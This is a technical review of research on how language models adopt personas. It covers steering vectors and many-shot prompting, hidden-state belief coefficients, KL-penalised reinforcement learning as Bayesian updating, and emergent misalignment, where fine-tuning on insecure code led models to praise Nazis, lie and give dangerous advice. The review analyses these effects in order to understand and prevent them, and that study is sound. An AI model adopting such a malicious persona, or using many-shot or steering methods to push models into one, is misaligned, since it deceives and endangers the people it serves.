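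The claim that steering changes the prior can be tested, because it predicts that a given steering strength shifts the log odds equally in short and long prompts. Steering could instead act as additional evidence. A constant piece of evidence would affect the log odds in the same way as a change in the prior, but discounted evidence would not. If steering with m = 1 were equivalent to one more example, it would raise the log odds by 1 at the start, as in the formula, but its effect would then shrink along with that of the other examples, and the crossover would come at 15 examples instead of 9.

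### What the experiments tested

Bigelow and colleagues used questionnaires for five personas. Three were psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, which Anil and colleagues had also used in their many-shot experiments. The other two were a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each questionnaire contains 1,000 questions asking whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona answers "yes" to half and "no" to the rest, so a model can't match it simply by agreeing with everything.

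The main experiments used the instruction-tuned models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, persona and steering strength, the researchers tested 25 example counts from 0 to 128. At each count, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. With 29 steering strengths, this gave 725 averages for each model-persona pair, and they fitted the four parameters to these averages.

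They checked the fits with ten-fold cross-validation. In each round, they set aside the whole learning curves for three neighbouring steering strengths (two in one round), fitted the parameters to the rest and predicted the missing curves. However, the other curves for the same model and persona had already determined the prior and the rate of learning, and most of the missing strengths lay between ones used in the fit. The check therefore tests whether steering shifts the learning curve as the formula requires, but not whether someone could predict the crossover for a new persona or model, or predict a long prompt's effect from short ones.

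The table shows the correlations between predictions and measurements. The values for the three main models are averages over the five personas.

| Model or task | Correlation for held-out probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | not reported |
| Traits with a high prior | 0.87 | not reported |
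| Sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 | not reported |

Steering towards a persona shifted the learning curve left, and steering away shifted it right. In a plot of steering strength against the number of examples, a fairly sharp boundary separated the persona's answers from the model's usual ones. The formula reproduced this boundary well, which supports the claim that the effects of examples and steering add in log odds.

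A high correlation does not guarantee accurate forecasts, though. If every predicted crossover were 20% too late, the correlation would still be perfect. The average error, measured in number of examples, would be more useful to someone who wants to limit the length of prompts.

The larger Llama model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona, but the formula fitted it equally well. The formula fitted less well for traits that models already express readily, such as an interest in science or music, where the probability sometimes rose more sharply or levelled off earlier. It still worked in the sentiment task, which had three possible answers and didn't involve personas. The examples in that task labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but with the labels' meanings permuted. The formula may therefore describe how models switch between any two familiar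 ways of answering.

Narcissism needed more examples than the other personas, and moderate steering also affected it less. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire gives a weaker signal of the persona, which would explain both results. The formula does not predict a connection between them, because a and γ are separate parameters. If traits that need more examples also generally respond less to steering, a theory with fewer free parameters might be possible.

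The researchers fitted the formula to average probabilities rather than to responses to individual prompts, and they note that it describes averages best. As with the many-shot curves, the average could change smoothly even if the model's responses to individual prompts switch abruptly.

### Is the discount derived?

Bigelow and colleagues add the discount to account for earlier findings that a model's surprise falls as a power law. Bayes' rule does not require it. They start with a likelihood that falls by a constant factor for each answer that contradicts a hypothesis. Because all the examples agree with the target persona and contradict its complement, the log odds would rise in proportion to N without the discount.

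Their derivation assumes that the surprise at the nth example, above its floor, is A n^(−α). Adding this up over N examples gives approximately

A / (1 − α) × N^(1−α)

They divide this total by N, the evidence that an ideal learner would count, to get a discount factor. Multiplying the original evidence by this factor gives γ N^(1−α), with γ = A / (1 − α). The exponent therefore comes from an assumption about the shape of the learning curve. The method comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, who applied it to training steps and obtained a crossover formula of the same form for when a network starts to memorize. Bigelow and colleagues apply it to examples in a prompt.

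The result is not quite consistent with the assumption behind it. The final formula gives the surprise at the persona's answer as ln(1 + e^(−log odds)). For large N, this is approximately e^(−b − γN^(1−α)), which falls faster than any power law. The table compares it with a power law whose exponent is 0.5, the value of α in the worked example. The two curves meet at 25 examples.

| Examples | Surprise under the belief dynamics formula | Surprise under the power law |
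|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.0000001 | 0.08 |

For surprise to fall as a power law towards zero, the log odds would have to grow in proportion to the logarithm of N. They do so under the Beta prior described earlier, where the log odds of compliance are ln((a + n) / b) and a and b are that prior's own parameters. The belief dynamics formula can approximate logarithmic growth over a limited range if α is close to one, but the two curves eventually diverge.

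The experiments provide little evidence about which tail is correct. Probabilities of 99.9% and 99.99% look almost the same on a chart, and the difference barely affects a correlation, although the surprise differs by a factor of ten. Anil and colleagues use logarithmic plots, which show this difference clearly. The choice of tail barely affects the predicted crossover, but it matters for estimating how often a model will still refuse after several hundred examples.

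Bayesian reasoning could still justify some discount. Statements in a questionnaire overlap, so the fiftieth callous statement is weaker evidence than the first. A model might also forget early examples, as some did in the coin-flip experiments. These explanations predict different results when the examples or their order change, but a single fitted exponent cannot distinguish between them.

### When steering stops resembling a prior

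If steering only changed the prior, sufficiently strong steering would make the persona certain. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the expected pattern held only for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two personas. Outside these ranges, the probability of the persona's answer converged to 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples.

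Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They analysed vectors made by subtracting average activations, the type that Bigelow and colleagues used. In a simplified model of a language model, they proved that steering raises the probability of the target concept along an S-shaped curve, which agrees with the belief dynamics formula. Real transformers also normalize their activations to a standard size, so a very large steering vector leaves almost nothing of the prompt in them. They proved that the output then approaches a fixed distribution determined by the steering vector alone.

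This would also explain the 50% figure. If an overwhelmed model answers "yes" to every question with the same probability q, it matches the persona with probability q on the half of the questions where the persona would answer "yes", and with probability 1 − q on the other half. The average is 50% whatever q is. The model's answers may therefore no longer depend on the question, so the result does not imply that the model is undecided between the persona and its usual character.

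Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their theory on eleven models and twelve concepts, including evil, joy and sycophancy. Another language model judged whether the concept appeared in freely written replies. The proportion of replies showing the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve, so the shape is not limited to yes-or-no questions. In some cases, though, the output degenerated into punctuation before the concept became common. They also found that even weak steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, by an amount that grows with the square of the steering strength. Changing the prior would have a similar effect, because shifting well-calibrated probabilities makes predictions worse.

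The straight-line assumption may fail even at moderate strengths. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that models' beliefs about the mean and spread of a series of numbers lie on curved surfaces in activation space. Moving in a straight line from a point on such a surface leads off it, into activations the model may never produce by itself. The study covered only numerical tasks, so it is not known whether beliefs about personas also lie on curved surfaces.

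Steering had no clear effect on another small model, Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model might encode the personas non-linearly or lack a distinct representation of them, or that the only method they tested for constructing vectors might have failed. In an additional experiment, vectors constructed from prompts with several examples had weaker effects than vectors constructed from a single question, after the researchers scaled them to the same length. They could not explain this result, which is surprising because a model should represent a persona more clearly after several examples of it.

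### Reading beliefs from hidden states

The belief dynamics formula infers a model's belief from its answers. Yan and colleagues instead tried to read the belief from hidden states, the activations that a network computes at each token. In their theory, a hidden state contains a weighted average of task vectors, one for each task the network has learned:

hidden state ≈ average state + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + … + β_Kθ_K + encoding of the current token

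Here θ_k is the vector for task k, and the weights β_k add up to one. If the network performs Bayesian inference in this way, β_k should equal the posterior probability of task k.

Small transformers trained on dice, regression problems and random sequences largely confirmed this. The weights closely followed the exact posterior probabilities as the text grew longer. Replacing the weights with random ones moved the networks' predictions towards the mixture of tasks given by the new weights, so the weights partly determined the output. For the dice, the average divergence from that mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

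Yan and colleagues applied the method to personas in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt listed up to 128 first-person statements typical of a psychopath, someone interested in science, or an agreeable person, and ended with the words "Another statement about myself:". They made a vector for each persona from separate prompts with 128 statements and measured how much of each vector the hidden state contained. The table gives the results for psychopathy. The last column is the share of the variation in the hidden state that the three persona vectors explained.

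| Statements | Psychopathy | Interest in science | Agreeableness | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 33% |
| 128 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 72% |

The coefficients behave somewhat like probabilities that concentrate on the right persona, but they are not calibrated ones. One of them is negative, and for interest in science the final coefficient on the correct persona was 1.04. The starting values of one third don't reflect the model's prior, because the researchers subtracted the average state of the three kinds of prompt, which makes the values equal when there are no statements. The final value also depends partly on how the persona vectors were made. They come from prompts with 128 statements, so a coefficient near one means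 that the hidden state resembles the state after 128 statements, but the model may not be certain.

Yan and colleagues also tested prompts of 32 statements that mixed the psychopath's with the science enthusiast's. The coefficient for psychopathy rose almost in a straight line with the proportion of psychopathic statements, which they regard as evidence of graded beliefs. But a Bayesian who assumed a single speaker would usually switch abruptly from one persona to the other near an even mixture, unless each statement were very weak evidence. If each statement favoured its own persona by 0.5 nats, 24 statements from one persona and eight from the other would give log odds of 8, or a probability above 99.9%. A hidden state that recorded the proportion of each kind of statement, or a belief that the speaker has a mixed character, would produce the straight line more naturally.

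In a separate test, Yan and colleagues used the yes-or-no format of Bigelow and colleagues with five personas. As the number of examples grew, the coefficient on the persona shown rose from 0.20 to about 0.7, and it correlated at 0.92 with the log odds of the persona's answers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the coefficient rose to 0.59 and the correlation was 0.97. Yan and colleagues describe these results as qualitative evidence because nobody knows the correct posterior for these models. They have not yet tested whether changing the persona coefficients changes the answers.

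The two theories also disagree about what is linear. Yan and colleagues treat the hidden state as a linear function of the posterior probabilities, while Bigelow and colleagues treat the log odds as a linear function of the activations. If the first relation held exactly, adding a fixed vector would change a probability by a fixed amount, for example from 2% to 12% or from 50% to 60%. The log odds would rise by 1.9 in the first case and by 0.4 in the second, but the belief dynamics formula requires them to rise equally. The correlations don't resolve this, because probabilities and log odds are almost linearly related over much of the range the coefficients covered. Both theories could also be right about different layers.

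### More than two personas

With several personas, the complement in the belief dynamics formula is no longer a single hypothesis, and some answers carry more evidence than others. Yan and colleagues point out that with five equally probable personas, a "yes" that only one of them would give conveys about 2.3 bits of information, while a "no" that four of them would give conveys only 0.3 bits. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues counts each as one example. Yan and colleagues suggest that this difference is one reason the coefficients rose less in the questionnaire than in the lists of statements.

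One could extend the formula by giving each persona its own prior and evidence term and converting the results into probabilities that add up to one. But each persona's evidence term would depend on which persona the examples illustrated, so five personas would require 25 evidence coefficients. The same difficulty led Arora and colleagues to tie their parameters together. Steering would also require a coefficient for each pairing of vector and persona, because a vector for psychopathy presumably makes narcissism more probable as well.

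A follow-up study suggests that similarities between concepts could reduce this number. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate short stories for six emotions after every sentence. They used the ratings to map the emotions, and the map closely resembled one based on people's judgments of emotion words. Steering the model towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The distance between two emotions on the map correlated with the effect of steering one on the other (r = 0.65). The correlation was weaker for six genres (r = 0.42). If personas have a similar structure, a theorist could estimate many of the side effects of steering from a few distances.

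The study has no equation for how evidence accumulates, since the effect of a new sentence on the ratings depends so much on its content. It also measured the emotional tone of whole stories rather than a speaker's traits. A research proposal posted in mid-2026 on the funding site Manifund aims to address this gap by formally defining a persona and testing for Bayesian persona selection in models' behaviour and activations. By late July, its author had reported preliminary results from a toy setting that mostly agreed with the basic predictions.

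## Fine-tuning as an update on evidence

A prompt and a fine-tuning run can contain the same examples, but the reasons for expecting in-context learning to be roughly Bayesian apply only to the prompt. Fine-tuning instead adjusts the network's weights after each batch of examples. For one common form of fine-tuning, however, an exact result connects the outcome to Bayes' rule.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

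In reinforcement learning, the model writes a text x, a reward function r gives it a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring texts more probable. If only the score mattered, the best possible model would write nothing but the highest-scoring text. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for leaving the original model, so that the algorithm maximizes

J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

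Here π₀ is the original model's distribution over texts, π is the new model's, and KL(π, π₀) is the divergence between them. The number β sets the price of moving away. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible model under this objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) in place of the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, which rewrites the objective as

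J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every π, and the second is greatest when π equals π*, so the best model is the posterior.

The hypotheses in this update are whole texts rather than personas, and the evidence is the assumption that the text is good. If one text scores two points more than another, its odds relative to the other rise 7.4-fold when β is 1 and 55-fold when β is 0.5. Halving β has the same effect as observing all the evidence twice. The developer therefore sets the strength of the evidence by choosing β, and longer training only brings the model closer to π*.

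A real network may never reach the optimum that the theorem describes. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view doesn't explain why reward in training runs grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the original model. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. The theorem doesn't apply to the outcome of a run stopped this way.

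### What happens to a mixture of personas

Korbak and colleagues do not discuss personas, but their formula applies to any mixture. Suppose the original model is a mixture in which persona k has weight w_k and writes text x with probability p_k(x). Multiplying every text's probability by exp(r(x)/β) produces another mixture:

new weight of persona k = w_k × Z_k / Z

new p_k(x) = p_k(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z_k

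Z_k is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the texts that persona k writes. The optimum therefore gives more weight to personas whose texts score well, and also changes what each persona writes.

For example, suppose the hostile and helpful personas start with equal weights, and the reward divides the odds of a cynical answer by ten.

| | Hostile persona | Helpful persona | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
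| Weight before training | 50% | 50% | |
| Weight after training | 21% | 79% | |
| Cynical answers before training | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Cynical answers after training | 47% | 4% | 13% |

If training changed only the personas' weights and not their behavior, the model would still give cynical answers 42% of the time. The rest of the improvement comes from the personas becoming less cynical. The hostile persona keeps a fifth of the weight but now hides its cynicism about half the time. Training would select among personas without changing them only if all of a persona's texts received the same score. So even ideal reinforcement learning would generally change both the priors and the ceilings of Arora and colleagues' learning curves.

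We can't tell from single answers how much of each change took place. A model with one persona that is cynical 13% of the time would satisfy the objective equally well.

The theorem also doesn't cover prompts outside training. With many prompts, the objective is a sum of separate terms, and the best distribution of answers to each prompt depends only on the rewards for those answers. Two models that agree on every training prompt therefore achieve the same objective value, however much they differ on other prompts. A Bayesian who believed that one persona answers every prompt would use evidence from cooking prompts to update predictions about political ones. If a real model does this too, the cause must lie in the network and the training algorithm.

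### Repeated examples in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning maximizes the probability the model assigns to a set of example answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that this also minimizes a divergence, measured from the examples to the model being trained, in which the original model does not appear. The pretrained weights matter only as a starting point. Given enough training, a sufficiently flexible network would reproduce the examples regardless of its prior.

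The difference is easiest to see when examples repeat. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, three cynical answers raised the probability of the hostile persona to 2.6%. A Bayesian who reads the same three answers twice more stays at 2.6%, while someone who mistook each reading for new evidence would reach 95%.

Supervised training behaves more like the second reader, because each pass over the data changes the weights as long as the loss can still fall. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a constraint that prevented emergent misalignment during one pass over the training data, but the misalignment eventually returned when training continued for several passes. A slow learner might need several passes to absorb the evidence in a dataset, so repetition doesn't rule out inference. But a Bayesian learner would stop updating at the posterior, and the supervised objective doesn't specify where that point is.

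### Gradient descent as sampling

Some researchers look for Bayesian inference in the weights instead. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small random batch of data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard (2020) estimated the probability that a trained network would compute a particular function, and compared it with the probability that randomly chosen weights would compute that function, given that they fitted the training data. The two were strongly correlated, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings.

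Other theoretical results concern long training runs. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) considers SGD with a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The weights keep fluctuating, and with suitable settings their long-run distribution approximates a posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, find that the local steady state of SGD, if one exists, is effectively a tempered posterior. Tempering multiplies all the log-likelihoods by a constant, so each example counts as more or less than one example.

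In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) consider it "likely false" that training real networks samples from the exact posterior. A noisier variant of SGD would do so in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary SGD shares this problem, and its distribution is also wrong on small scales. Scherlis and Belrose endorse a weaker hypothesis, that the probability of training ending in a given large region of low loss is roughly proportional to that region's prior probability.

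Even if the weaker hypothesis is true, it does not establish that fine-tuning updates a distribution over personas. The prior in these studies typically comes from random initial weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from one particular pretrained network and may last only a few dozen steps. Sampling from a posterior also differs from averaging over it. If the posterior probability of a hostile persona were 20%, sampling would produce a hostile model in about one in five training runs. Under the persona selection model, every run should produce a model that gives the hostile persona a weight of 20%.

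### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in early 2025, and their experiment is the standard test for these ideas. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the Assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

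The frequency of such answers depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original figures as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered ones. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. The 6% is therefore the fairer estimate of how far the misalignment spread. An answer counted only if a judge model rated it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

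Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code, and the other, the educational control, had the same insecure answers but the user requested them for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions.

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations of the spread. On the inference account, bad code is evidence about its author, and the model revises a representation of the author that affects its answers on every subject. On the accumulation account, the adjustments that teach the model to write bad code also happen to affect its other behaviour. The educational control favours inference, because a helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it. The likelihood ratio of each example is then close to one, so the same code should have little effect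 on the persona.

Later results make this control less decisive. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but 7.1% when they worded the questions like the training requests. In Nadaf's experiments, a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational data, slightly more than the 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the insecure data.

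Nadaf also examined the first training step. On the same code, the insecure version pushed the model towards misaligned answers harder than the educational version did, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared. After adjusting for step size, ordinary chat data pushed harder than insecure code. The code's implied intention evidently matters, but it plays only a small part in determining the direction of a training step.

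### The sum for 6,000 examples

Suppose that the Assistant is either helpful or malicious, and that a malicious assistant is only 1% more likely than a helpful one to write each insecure answer. The likelihood ratio is then 1.01, and each example adds ln 1.01, or about 0.00995 nats, to the log odds. Over the whole dataset this comes to

6,000 × 0.00995 = 59.7 nats

Prior odds of one in a billion correspond to −20.7 nats, so the log odds end at about +39. The two personas become equally probable after 2,083 examples, roughly a third of the way through, and by the end the probability of the helpful persona is close to zero. Simple updating therefore predicts that the model would be malicious nearly all the time, but the real model gave misaligned answers to 6% or 20% of questions.

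A smaller ratio can produce either figure, but only within a very narrow range.

| Likelihood ratio per example | Total evidence, in nats | Final probability of the malicious persona |
|---|---|---|
| 1.002 | 12.0 | 0.016% |
| 1.003 | 18.0 | 6% |
| 1.004 | 24.0 | 96% |
| 1.01 | 59.7 | over 99.9999% |

A partial effect would therefore be a coincidence, and it would be strange for other models and other sets of bad advice to produce partial effects too. The informal account avoids this problem because it predicts only that malicious behaviour should become more common. Putting numbers into that account shows that at least one assumption in the simple calculation is wrong.

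### Evidence against optimization steps

One assumption is that the examples alone determine the size of the update. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and compared each open model at several stages of training with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both training runs. In the runs that produced misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. They conclude that the misalignment results from training for too long.

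The late onset is compatible with Bayesian updating. These runs made a single pass through 5,400 examples in 43 steps, so every step brought new evidence, and a persona with a low prior barely shows until its log odds approach zero. With a likelihood ratio of 1.01 per example and prior odds of one in a billion, the persona would reach even odds after about 16 steps. In these runs, the last stage without significant misalignment ranged from step 8 to step 36.

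Their result on learning rates is harder to reconcile with pure inference. When they reduced GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, the model lost 76.5% of its misalignment but kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. Bayesian updating has no learning rate, so the same examples should lead to the same posterior. One could treat the lower rate as a discount on the evidence that left enough to learn the task but not enough to change the persona. The discount would then depend on the training procedure and couldn't be determined from the examples alone.

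The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, also matters. In a 2026 forum post about work with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, Jason reported that optimizers that concentrate these changes in fewer directions damage alignment more. In the same work, model size hardly mattered, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually rose logarithmically as training loss fell, and that the learning schedule made little difference. Training loss may therefore be a good guide to misalignment under one optimizer but not be comparable across optimizers.

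### Repairing the calculation

Another doubtful assumption is that the 6,000 examples are independent. Marks estimated in an online discussion that about a sixth of them contain the same mistake, a command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. If the dataset contained only 100 distinct lessons and each counted once, a ratio of 1.01 would add just one nat, and the ratio would have to be about 1.2 to produce a visible effect. In that case, the variety of the examples should matter more than their number. Nadaf found some support for this prediction. A fixed number of bad examples caused more broad misalignment when they covered four subjects, and the diversity of the data alone did not account for the increase.

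The examples also differ in how strong they are as evidence. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing a fifth of the bad examples can lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which fifth is chosen. In the simple calculation, removing any fifth would leave 48 nats of evidence and have no visible effect. The increase suggests that some bad examples favour a more innocent persona, perhaps because they look like honest mistakes.

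This points to a third persona that the two-persona calculation omits, a careless coder who means no harm. Insecure code is evidence for both the careless coder and the saboteur over a competent helper. If careless coders start out 99 times as common as saboteurs and write exactly the same code, the saboteur's share never exceeds 1%, however many examples there are. The model should then become sloppy instead of malicious, and flaws that look deliberate should push it further toward malice than ordinary ones. But a small difference between the two personas could overcome the saboteur's low starting share. If a saboteur were just 0.1% more likely than a careless coder to write each example, 6,000 independent examples would bring the saboteur's share to about 80%.

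A malicious persona might also misbehave only some of the time. The posterior probability of that persona could then be close to 100% even though most answers are harmless, and further examples of the same kind would not raise the rate of misaligned answers. Asking several questions in one conversation would test this. If the model is a mixture and a persona with 20% of the weight always misbehaves, more misaligned answers should follow the first almost every time. If a single persona misbehaves at random 20% of the time, the second answer should be misaligned 20% of the time, whatever the first was.

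The rate of misbehaviour depends on context, so a fixed rate can't be the whole explanation. Dubiński and colleagues note that misaligned answers from the original GPT-4o models rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the plain questions. When the instructions asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code.

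These results fit a persona tied to context. Ordinary conversations are evidence against an Assistant that is always malicious, but not against one that is malicious only around code. The small difference between 22.3% and 25.0% also suggests that the posterior probability of a persona that misbehaves occasionally is already near its maximum. However, misalignment on some individual questions fell as the share of insecure code rose, which a simple update on more evidence of malice would not produce. The researchers ruled out chance as the reason for the decline.

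The insecure-code training data contain no ordinary conversations, so they may fit a persona that is malicious only in code as well as one that is malicious everywhere. If so, something other than the data must favour the general persona. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025), one of the original experimenters, suggests that the training rewards malice in code and puts no pressure on the model to stay aligned elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* adds that models can learn the narrow behaviour, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. In Bayesian terms, general malice has the higher prior, though this prior reflects how networks learn as well as how often such characters appear in text.

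In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) use the effect of context to argue against persona explanations. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activations. The further the prompt, the less misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern. Presenting the same content in a different format, such as code instead of advice, also reduced misalignment by about half on average.

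This decline counts strongly against a complete switch to one evil character who behaves the same everywhere. It counts less against personas tied to context, which would also fade with distance from the training data. But any theory on which networks treat similar inputs similarly predicts the same decline, so the correlation doesn't specifically support personas. Surface features such as response length also complicate the interpretation. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that misaligned models seemed to recover quickly with further training, but that most of the recovery vanished once they controlled for response length.

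Finally, each new example might add less evidence than the one before, as in the formulas of Wurgaft and colleagues and Bigelow and colleagues. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, 6,000 examples would count as only 77, and a likelihood ratio of 1.28 would give the malicious persona a final probability of 20%. But doubling the dataset would raise that probability to 99.9%, so a discount of this size only delays near-total conversion. Tempering has the same weakness because it is equivalent to a smaller likelihood ratio.

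All these repairs assume that the personas survive fine-tuning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on harmful data became worse at playing assigned characters. They chose extreme ratings on questionnaires more often, and their answers varied more when the same character was asked the same question again. Changing the weights in a mixture of personas does not explain why a model can no longer keep its characters distinct.

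### Would the opposite result have fitted too?

The theory can be repaired in so many ways that no outcome may have been able to contradict it. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, raised this objection in the online discussion of *The Persona Selection Model*. Gao argued that most people who write insecure code are poorly trained and mean well, so if the fine-tuned models had stayed benign, the theory's supporters could have cited this base rate and counted the result as a success. Gao wanted predictions made before the results were known.

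Marks replied that the base rate does not matter when comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. The theory requires only that malicious people are more likely than others to write such code. If they are, fine-tuning on it should increase malicious behaviour from whatever level it started at. Marks added that the examples did not look like ordinary mistakes, because the Assistant fills in only a few lines each time and those lines always contain a flaw. In one example Marks picked at random, the code used a Python function whose documentation carries a prominent security warning.

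For a single example, both arguments are correct. If there are 99 careless coders for every saboteur, and a saboteur is twice as likely to write a given piece of code, seeing that code raises the probability of a saboteur from 1% to about 2%, but the author is still almost certainly careless. Over thousands of examples, the base rate matters little unless careless coders would be about as likely as saboteurs to produce the whole dataset. At the same base rate, if careless coders leave a flaw in 30% of programs and saboteurs leave one in every program, four flawed programs in a row are enough to make a saboteur the more probable author. Gao's alternative therefore works only if the coders are careless in the same way every time, or if the examples count as very few independent ones.

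Marks's reply establishes the direction of the change but not its size. If the likelihood ratio had been barely above one, the increase would have been too small to detect, so a null result could still have been explained away. Marks also mentioned a related experiment in which models trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer as if they lived in the 19th century. Gao conceded that the opposite result would have been harder to explain in that experiment, since few modern writers use such names.

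The history of emergent misalignment supports Gao's request for advance predictions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a pre-registered survey of experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. This does not refute the persona account, since the experts may not have been reasoning about personas, but it shows that the result was far from obvious beforehand. Marks said that emergent misalignment was one of the reasons they came to take personas seriously, so it cannot also serve as an independent test of the persona account.

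## Experiments on how narrow fine-tuning spreads

Researchers still disagree about why narrow training data have such broad effects, and the benchmark *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open. The insecure-code result fits both the inference account, in which the model updates its estimate of the author, and the accumulation account, in which the spread is a by-product of the weight changes.

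The accounts have some mathematics in common. If training moves the weights by a small step u, any other measurable behaviour M changes by approximately

change in M = ∇M · u

where ∇M is the gradient of M, the direction in the weights that raises M fastest. Spread of any kind requires this product to differ from zero. On the inference account, the product should depend on what the examples imply about their author. On the accumulation account, it may depend on anything the training data and the test question have in common, such as format or vocabulary.

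Nadaf lists three points on which the predictions differ. If the inference account is right, the connection between narrow and broad misbehaviour should exist before training, keeping a particular representation out of training should prevent the spread, and the same amount of bad data should do more damage when it covers more subjects.

A small calculation explains the last prediction. Suppose one author in 100 is reckless about any given subject, independently of the others, and one in 10,000 is reckless about everything. After reading reckless medical advice, a Bayesian considers an author who is reckless only about medicine 100 times as probable as a generally reckless one. If the reckless advice also covers finance, sport and code, an author who is independently reckless about all four subjects has a prior probability of only one in 100 million, so the generally reckless author is 10,000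 times as probable. More reckless medical advice would not have this effect, because both authors would write it.

### A persona subspace in one model

Nadaf tested these predictions on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and first looked for a representation of a text's writer before any fine-tuning. The model wrote a response under neutral instructions, then processed that response twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as carefully cautious. The response was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the prompts. Nadaf used 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code) and, for each subject, kept the subspace spanned by the four main directions of difference.

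The persona subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 51%. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of the 5,120-dimensional activations would overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.08%, on average. Subspaces for contrasts in writing style overlapped even more across subjects, by 80%, but only 18% of the shared persona subspace lay within the shared style subspace, so recklessness seems mostly distinct from style. The model evidently represents a reckless writer in a similar way across subjects, but these overlaps don't measure the probability it assigns to such a writer.

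Nadaf then intervened on this subspace. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model rated as misaligned.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice, no intervention | 27.7% |
| Subspace removed from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same size removed instead | 27.5% |
| Subspace added to the original model, at five increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

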